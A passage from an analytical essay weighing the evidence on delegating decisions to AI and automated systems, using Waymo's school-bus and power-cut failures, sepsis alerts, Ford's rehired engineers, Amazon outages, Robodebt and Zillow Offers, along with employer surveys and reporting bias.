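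The model's performance also varied a good deal between hospitals. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. Accuracy was lowest at the two specialist centres, Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University, which had more complicated patients and more sepsis cases that began after the patient had left the emergency department. The researchers think the model is better at recognising infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that develop in hospital.

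These averages exclude some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count. The model had no usable score for them, so the researchers left them out of the AUC. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would not know that it needed another way to find these patients.

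### 271 million miles

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a much better average record. It reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Average human driver | Waymo | Reduction |
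|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

This is Waymo's own analysis, but it uses crash reports that the company must file with the government, and Waymo publishes the data for others to check. The figures for human drivers come from police records. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive and adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes, which the regulator estimates at 32% of all injury crashes. That allowance is uncertain, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, compared with 82%.

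The record is good evidence for delegating ordinary city driving. The 271 million miles also include whatever unusual situations the cars met, so any trouble with edge cases was too rare or too mild to outweigh the good results from the rest of the driving.

### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 some of Waymo's cars began to slow or stop for such buses and then drive on while children were still getting on or off.

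Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The software already had a feature to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other vehicles would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly register that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road. Waiting for a school bus and keeping out of a bus's way are both sensible rules, but a learner driver would know to wait when children are crossing.

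Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, which for software means giving notice of the defect and its remedy. By then it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses.

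The violations continued. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted its 20th of the school year by 1 December. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) puts the total at 23 by late January. Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, but that count starts four months before the faulty release reached the fleet, so the release may not explain all nine.

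On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when every car supposedly had the fix. Waymo replied, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Part of that time was the summer holidays, when few school buses run. If the problem has gone, some later change probably fixed it.

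None of these incidents affects the crash comparison, because none ended in a crash. If one car had seriously injured a child beside a bus, Waymo's total would have risen only from about 3 serious crashes to 4, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen only from 95% to 93%. A system can therefore have an excellent average and still fail repeatedly on one kind of case, so people who want to find such failures have to count that kind separately.

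Human drivers also commit violations around school buses. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief refers to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin and claims that Waymo does better. He may be right, but a fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that each group encountered, which the citywide total does not provide.

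### The people kept in reserve

Waymo's cars can refer a difficulty to remote staff, who answer questions but do not drive the car. This kind of referral, described earlier, failed in two ways that winter.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and the car drove past. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which has not yet determined the cause. Five other vehicles, apparently with human drivers, also passed the bus.

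The software referred the right case and sent the right question with it. The human backup made the mistake, perhaps because the camera image showed her less than she would have seen on site. The results of referring cases to a person depend on what that person can see as well as on her experience.

The other failure involved many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes Waymo cars freezing mid-ride and standing in the street with their hazard lights on.

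Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light, a recorded rare case with a well-known rule, as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed, a precaution dating from the company's first operations that had been adequate in smaller power cuts. This time the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

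Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard to do if the remote-help system treats every car as a separate case.

Unusual cases often arrive together in this way because they share a cause. The loan office described earlier, which refers 500 of its 10,000 cases a year to a senior officer, would be just as exposed. She can decide about 8 files in a full working day, and on average only 2 a day reach her. If something like the restaurant closures of 2020 sent her 300 in one week, she would need seven and a half weeks to clear them at 8 a day. To finish within the week she would have to decide 60 a day, which leaves about 8 minutes for a file that usually gets an hour. Her 85% accuracy on edge cases would probably fall, while the bank would be relying on it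 more than at any other time of the year.

Hospitals had a similar problem in 2020. Karandeep Singh, who helped count the sepsis alerts, said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

Organisations without AI also struggle when many things go wrong at once. Police officers had to direct traffic at San Francisco's junctions, and the city asked people to stay at home. But each human driver can use her own judgement at a junction where the traffic lights are out, so the number of people available to make decisions grows with the number of cars. If an organisation delegates the driving to AI and keeps a small team for difficult situations, that number stays fixed. It could employ a larger team, but most of its members would have little to do on an ordinary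 day.

To reduce the number of questions from its cars, Waymo announced an update that gives them information about local power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue of questions, but it also removes a check from some crossings that may have needed it.

### Correcting a whole fleet

Waymo's response to the power cut illustrates the advantage that a developer can correct every copy of a system at once, while people mostly learn one by one.

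On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed instead of stopping. The water was impassable. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted its whole fleet the same day, keeping cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The later recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo's measure was closer to a taxi firm radioing all its drivers to stay away from flood water than to teaching them to judge it, which no firm could do for several thousand drivers in a day. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still working on a permanent remedy.

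The school bus incidents show two limits to this advantage. A single software release spread the same faulty behaviour to the whole fleet within weeks, and a correction helps only if the engineers have understood the failure. Waymo completed the update about eight weeks after the first incident that it knows of, which happened on 22 September, and most of the incidents in NHTSA's investigation happened after the update. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met Austin's school district in December to collect data on the buses' light patterns. This suggests that the conflict between two rules was not the only problem.

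Waymo can update every car because it owns them all, whereas Epic's customers decide when to change models. In August 2025, nearly three years after the second version of Epic's model came out, 95 healthcare organisations were using it and more than 100 still had the first, according to the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues. A bank that buys its lending model from a vendor is in the same position as Epic's customers, and may keep using a version with known faults because replacing it takes money and staff time.

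People also learn partly as a group. Waymo's safety chief has congratulated Austin's school district on reducing violations by human drivers. Such efforts are slower than a software update and work less uniformly.

### What the records leave out

A failure can be corrected only after someone notices it. Austin's violations came to light because the school district's buses carry cameras that film passing cars. In a city without these cameras, such violations might have gone on for much longer. NHTSA opened its first investigation after a single news report about a school bus in Atlanta. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) concludes that similar incidents had very probably happened before, noting that Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week.

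Hospital records have a subtler gap. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If the doctors and the model both missed a case, the study recorded that the model had correctly found no sepsis. If the model correctly flagged sepsis but the doctors ignored the alert, the study recorded a false alarm.

Operating records also reveal little about how a senior person would have handled the same cases. Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, a group that includes drunk and distracted people, rather than with experienced drivers who have long crash-free records. The sepsis researchers did compare their model with clinicians. When the model caught a case, its first alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before anyone ordered antibiotics or a relevant test, depending on the site. But they didn't separate senior clinicians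 from junior ones, or report how often an experienced nurse was already worried when the alert came.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how much a safety comparison depends on the human driver it assumes. On 23 January 2026 a girl on her way to school ran out from behind a double-parked car, and a Waymo vehicle hit her, causing minor injuries. In a statement quoted by Blad, Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison starts from the moment she appeared. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a driver with years of experience on school runs might already have been going more slowly. NHTSA is examining whether the car's speed and behaviour were suitable for a street beside a school at drop-off time. Researchers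 could test a few dozen experienced drivers in a simulation of the same street to learn what they would have done.

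## Case reports and surveys from organisations

Waymo has to report its crashes to a regulator. Most organisations that hand decisions to software publish nothing similar, so outsiders learn about them from press briefings, leaked documents, public inquiries and surveys. Cases at Ford, Amazon, the Australian government and the property company Zillow seem at first to support the objection to delegation, but how far they do depends on who made the decisions before, what the system lacked, what went wrong, and what else could explain the failure.

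### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the carmaker had depended too heavily on automated tools to improve vehicle quality. Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly expected that feeding its design requirements to AI would produce a high-quality product. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said it had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, which carries Bloomberg's report, reports that Ford addressed the problem by hiring 350 veteran engineers over three years to train younger staff and reprogram the tools.

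Experienced engineers used to do much of the work of finding weak points in a design. TechSpot reports that as they left, much of what they knew never reached the data used to train the AI systems, often because nobody had written it down. A design requirement states what a part must do, but it may omit how earlier versions of the part failed.

Ford has been much less specific about what went wrong. Its recalls were costing $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*. But the executives' reported remarks don't connect any recall to a defect that a tool let through and a veteran would have caught. "Automated quality systems" is also a broad term that could include software that doesn't use machine learning.

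The admission deserves some weight because Ford can see its own defect records and, as it is still investing in AI, has little reason to exaggerate the technology's failings. However, the executives spoke the day before Ford came top of a quality ranking, when talking about a mistake and the recovery from it would do them little harm. Ford's (2026) press release about the ranking describes the veterans' work at length but does not mention any AI tool falling short.

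The number of people who came back is also unclear. The press release says Ford hired roughly 300 veterans. Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* reproduces a later statement from Ford, which gives more than 350 specialists added "through internal promotions or new talent". GoAuto combines these accounts and says Ford had brought back, hired or promoted around 350. Bloomberg reports that many were former employees and others came from suppliers. Engineers promoted from within had never left, so fewer than 350 must have been rehired, but Ford has not said how many.

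Moore (2026) reports in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality* that, according to Poon, many of the most experienced engineers retired or left before Ford had built their knowledge into its AI systems. Many headlines told a simpler story. Tom's Guide ran *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*, and other outlets wrote that Ford had fired its best engineers.

Ford did dismiss engineers in those years. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the company cut 3,000 white-collar workers and 1,000 contractors in the summer of 2022, then several hundred more salaried staff in June 2023, most of them in engineering. Ford said it made these cuts to reduce costs during its move to electric vehicles. Some of the people it dismissed may have had the knowledge it later missed, but that doesn't mean Ford dismissed them because AI could do their jobs.

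The motive makes no difference to the quality of the next design, because the knowledge is lost either way. It does affect whether the case supports the claim that delegation removes senior staff from decisions. Ford may have lost its veterans for one reason and automated for another, and noticed only later that the tools depended on people who had left. An organisation could avoid that mistake by finding out what its experienced staff know before offering them early retirement.

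### The quality ranking

Ford attributes its ranking in JD Power's Initial Quality Study to its own efforts. The study counts the problems owners report in their first 90 days with a new car, supplemented by repair records. JD Power (2026) surveyed 78,514 buyers and lessees of 2026 models, and Ford had the fewest problems of any mass-market brand.

| Problems per 100 vehicles | 2025 | 2026 | Improvement |
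|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 193 | 152 | 41 |
| Whole industry | 192 | 175 | 17 |

Ford made a large improvement in a single year, going from about average to well above it. The industry as a whole improved by 17 points without Ford's veterans, so Ford's own changes might explain the remaining 24 points of its gain. First place by itself means less, because Nissan was only 4 points behind.

The study counts anything that owners regard as a problem, however trivial. Cupholders contributed more than anything else to the industry's improvement. The study does not count a part that fails in its third winter, although decades of experience with past designs ought to help most with such failures.

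Timing is another difficulty. Ford hired its veterans gradually over three years, and they review designs before parts reach the factory. The F-150, Mustang and Super Duty, which won their segments, all use basic designs that went on sale by 2023. The veterans could have influenced later changes to these vehicles, but they arrived too late for most of the original design decisions.

Ford also put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one manager in 2023. It brought suppliers into the design process earlier, and it credits this with a 30% fall in launch problems over a year. Its biggest gain in the ranking was in infotainment (screens, sound and phone connections), which depends heavily on software. Ford had set up a 40-person team to check software before release and added more than 100,000 AI-driven tests aimed at edge cases, according to TechSpot. It also replaced about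 two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, which somewhat weakens the argument for the value of long service.

A web version of the announcement by Ford (2026) lists AI vision systems among the causes of the improvement, so some of it may have come from more automation. These systems use cameras to check details such as hose and electrical connections on the assembly line, and alert the operator if something is wrong. Rogelberg reports that 33 plants use them, with more than 1,000 cameras. Ford seems to have given AI the routine work, such as checking the same connection thousands of times a day, and veterans the work that is more like imagining how a new connector might fail.

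Ford's recall figures are less flattering. *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs* (Kalmowitz, 2026) reports that Ford had issued 75 recalls covering 14.0 million vehicles by 24 September 2026, compared with 153 covering 13.0 million in all of 2025. Galhotra calls recalls a lagging indicator, which is fair because many concern cars built years ago. They will therefore be a better test of the veterans' work in about 2030 than they are now.

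Ford could provide better evidence quite easily. Its veterans run mandatory weekly design reviews, so the company could list the faults they find, note which ones the automated tools had missed, and ask some newer engineers to review the same designs. This would show how many faults the tools miss and how many of those take long experience to see.

### Amazon's outdated wiki

Amazon's retail website failed several times in early March 2026. The worst failure lasted six hours and left shoppers unable to check out or see prices. The Financial Times then reported, from internal emails and briefings, that AI-assisted software changes had contributed to a series of incidents. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve such changes. That rule would amount to an official judgement that AI assistance does not make up for a junior engineer's lack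 of experience.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the rule in its title as fact. Amazon denies having such a rule in a public statement. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) and *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) record several other differences between the accounts.

| | Press reports based on internal documents | Amazon |
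|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the incidents | One factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025 | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Senior approval of AI-assisted changes | Required for junior and mid-level engineers | Not required |
| The meeting about the outages | A "deep dive" into what went wrong | A routine weekly review |

The documents are not public, so outsiders can't settle this. The Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. A manager might have done that out of embarrassment or after finding that the claim was wrong. Amazon also says that the newspaper corrected some of its initial claims.

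The two accounts of the approval rule may also be compatible, since Amazon could have discussed a rule and then adopted something narrower or nothing at all. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, reportedly wrote before the meeting that it would be used partly to introduce new safeguards, including senior approval. CNBC separately reported his plan to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shop.

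Amazon confirms one incident in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The decision remained the engineer's after the tool was introduced, so formally this was advice rather than delegation. The tool lacked the information that the page was out of date. A colleague who had worked on the system for years might have known that, perhaps because she had helped to replace whatever the page described.

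A new hire would probably have made the same mistake, so the case fits the comparison that critics of delegation draw between AI systems and new staff. But a new hire could have made it without AI, by reading the wiki. The tool may have made the error more likely, since its answer may leave out when the old page was last edited, which someone reading the page itself can see.

Amazon maintains that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and blames its own systems for letting a user's error spread further than it should have. Bad advice from the AI tool could still have started the failure, with weak safeguards then making it worse. Calling the episode a user error also puts the engineer close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because he acted on advice that the company's tool had drawn from a page the company had left uncorrected.

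Staff cuts are another possible cause. Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January 2026. Some of those workers may have known which pages not to trust, but no published evidence connects the layoffs with the outages.

These incidents are also separate from an earlier dispute about Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, and combining the two stories would give a higher count of AI failures than either contains. According to GeekWire, Amazon rebutted a report that its AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at AWS. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates that rebuttal to about 20 February and the company's rebuttal about the retail website to 11 March.

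An approval rule like the reported one would take up a lot of senior engineers' time. Suppose ten junior engineers each make eight AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours a day, or two and a half senior engineers working full time. With only one reviewer, each change would get about six minutes. Reviews would take less time if approval were required only for changes that could bring down the checkout, regardless of who made them or what tool they used.

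### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, claimed to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. It is the best documented of the four cases because the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which had the power to compel evidence, investigated it. In its 2023 *Report*, the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

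The trouble came from comparing records that covered different periods. Australia calculates many benefits from what a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office's records gave employers' totals for longer periods, often a whole year. When the records disagreed, staff used to investigate and could ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the difference themselves. If they did not, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the period.

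Someone might earn A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then lose her job and claim benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, reporting everything correctly.

| Income per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Averaging adds A$1,000 of false income to each of the 13 fortnights in which she received benefit. Under a simplified income test that withdraws 50 cents of benefit for every dollar of income above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid A$450 each fortnight. She would get a demand for A$5,850 although she owed nothing.

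The calculation works only if a person earns about the same every fortnight. Irregular earnings were common among recipients, many of whom did casual work or claimed benefit for only part of the year. Because the rule failed in ordinary cases, Robodebt provides little evidence about how often edge cases cause harm.

It was also a fixed rule and learned nothing from data. A more sophisticated system would have had the same problem if it received only the annual total, because that total does not show when the money arrived. An officer with thirty years' service could not have worked out the timing from the total either, but she would have known to ask for the payslips, and this was the main step the scheme removed.

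Some people in the government understood the problem. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averaged income in this way was inconsistent with the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised detailed concerns with senior management in 2017. Their warnings did not stop the scheme, which suggests that keeping experienced staff is not enough if managers can ignore their warnings.

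The large savings the government expected largely explain why they did. The scheme also allowed it to pursue far more people than staff could have investigated by hand. Ministers and officials chose to shift the burden of proof onto recipients, and a paper-based scheme with the same rule would have been just as unlawful. But automation let the government make the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times without the many extra caseworkers a paper-based scheme would have needed, who would have seen the mistake again and again.

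In 2020 the government agreed to repay about A$720 million. The case supports the objection's point about responsibility better than its point about edge cases. As with the Dutch agencies, discretion had passed to the system's designers, and it took a royal commission to establish who had known what.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, bought houses directly from owners, made small repairs and resold them. It relied on algorithms to estimate what each house would sell for a few months later. In November 2021 it announced it was closing the business, called Zillow Offers, and cutting about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter alone.

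Zillow also employed analysts who could adjust the algorithm's price. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that the company had limited the analysts' power to change prices and raised the algorithm's offers to win more sellers, because it wanted to buy houses faster and catch up with a rival. Shareholders made similar allegations in a lawsuit. Newspaper reporting and a plaintiff's allegations are weaker evidence than a court's findings, and they do not establish how many purchases the limits affected or what the analysts would have paid instead.

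Zillow's explanation was that house prices had proved much harder to forecast than it expected. Prices had risen extraordinarily fast during the pandemic, but the rise slowed in the summer of 2021, while Zillow was buying thousands of houses. An analyst might have noticed that a house backed onto a noisy road, which the algorithm's data did not show. It's much less clear that she would have foreseen the slowdown, since no analyst had worked in a market quite like that before.

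If Zillow did deliberately raise its offers, some of the loss came from managers' decisions rather than the algorithm. Restricting the analysts was defensible in principle, given how overrides turned out at the car-parts chain, though local facts about a house are the kind of information that can justify an override.

The business was also vulnerable because owners choose whether to sell. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 offers, half of them 5% too high and half 5% too low. If 30% of owners accept the high offers and only 10% accept the low ones, the company buys 150 houses for too much and 50 for too little. It overpays by 2.5% on average even though its estimates were right on average, which can wipe out the profit on a resale. Human buyers face the same problem, but a company that makes thousands of offers will run into it much faster.

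Opendoor, a larger rival that also used algorithms, avoided a comparable write-down in the same quarter, which suggests that Zillow's particular decisions mattered. But a year later, after mortgage rates had risen sharply, Opendoor took a write-down larger than Zillow's, so owning thousands of houses was risky however the company priced them.

### What employers report

Surveys cover far more organisations than case reports, but in much less detail. The recruitment firm Robert Half surveyed about 2,000 US hiring managers, of whom 32% reported rehiring after cutting jobs because of AI. Of those who had rehired, 40% (about 13% of the whole sample) cited institutional knowledge, the understanding of an organisation that people build up by working there.

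Institutional knowledge includes more than edge cases. A manager who cites it might mean that nobody else knew how to handle an unusual customer, or only that nobody else could find the contracts. The survey also counts managers rather than jobs, so a manager who brought back one bookkeeper counts as much as one who brought back 300 engineers. And managers may find it easier to say that they missed people's knowledge than to admit that they cut too many jobs to meet a budget.

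In a 2025 survey of business leaders by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, 39% said they had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI. Of those, 55% (about 21% of all the leaders surveyed) said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies.

The survey's wording does not specify what the leaders regretted. A leader who dismissed the wrong people, or handled the dismissals badly, could give the same answer as one whose AI system had failed. Some may have regretted dismissing too few people.

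Both companies have a commercial interest in these results. Robert Half earns fees when employers hire, and Orgvue's software is more attractive to leaders who think they planned their last redundancies badly. These interests may have influenced which questions the companies asked and which answers they publicised, though they don't make the figures false. Neither survey measured whether decisions had become worse, and neither included the staff who had left.

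Spending and employment records avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on what managers say. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, can see what its customers spend on AI, and Revelio Labs estimates the size of companies' workforces from sources such as online professional profiles. Together they found that heavy adopters of AI increased their headcount, which is evidence against the idea that such firms are generally cutting staff.

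The Ramp analysis does not show that AI caused the growth. A company that is doing well can afford both more software and more people, and Ramp's customers may differ from other employers. Total headcount also does not measure changes in experience. If a firm has 100 employees, 20 of them long-serving, and loses 8 of those 20 while hiring 18 newcomers, its headcount rises by 10% but its number of long-serving staff falls by 40%. The analysis is therefore compatible with the payroll evidence on young workers described earlier.

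### Which failures become public

Ford's press briefing shows how one event can look like many. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* (2026), an entry in an automated monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI, lists 11 articles from two days in June. The monitor's software classified seven as describing an AI incident and four as background information, though all concerned the same announcement. It gave different labels to two articles from Bloomberg outlets.

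The entry's summary, also written by AI, states that Ford replaced experienced engineers with AI systems and that this led to 94 recalls. That goes well beyond what the executives said. One classification also refers to fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system, which is a different technology from the tools that check designs and parts. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views, but a researcher who counted the monitor's entries or articles could still pick up these mistakes.

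Journalists had good reason to cover the story, because a famous company admitting that it needed its old engineers is more newsworthy than a company whose software works as planned. Suppose 1,000 firms delegate some decisions to AI and 50 of them have serious failures. If the press covers one failure in five and one success in a hundred, readers will see 10 failures and about 10 successes. They might conclude that half of such projects fail, when the true share is 5%.

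Failures are easiest to see when customers notice at once, as they did at Amazon, or when a listed company has to report a loss, as Zillow did. Executives can also cite AI to make layoffs sound forward-looking, and later to make a loss sound like a technical problem, when an ordinary management mistake caused both.

Other failures stay hidden because each person affected sees only one decision. A wrongly refused loan applicant does not know about the others and may accept that the refusal was right. If a system makes 400 such mistakes and one applicant in a hundred complains, the lender receives four complaints. A manager could easily treat them as isolated errors, especially if nobody on the staff is senior enough to recognise what they have in common.

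In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several Robodebt cases that averaging could not prove a debt. Officials could read these rulings, but the department did not appeal and kept sending out demands. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn from them that they had a defence. This is partly why Robodebt stayed in operation for years.
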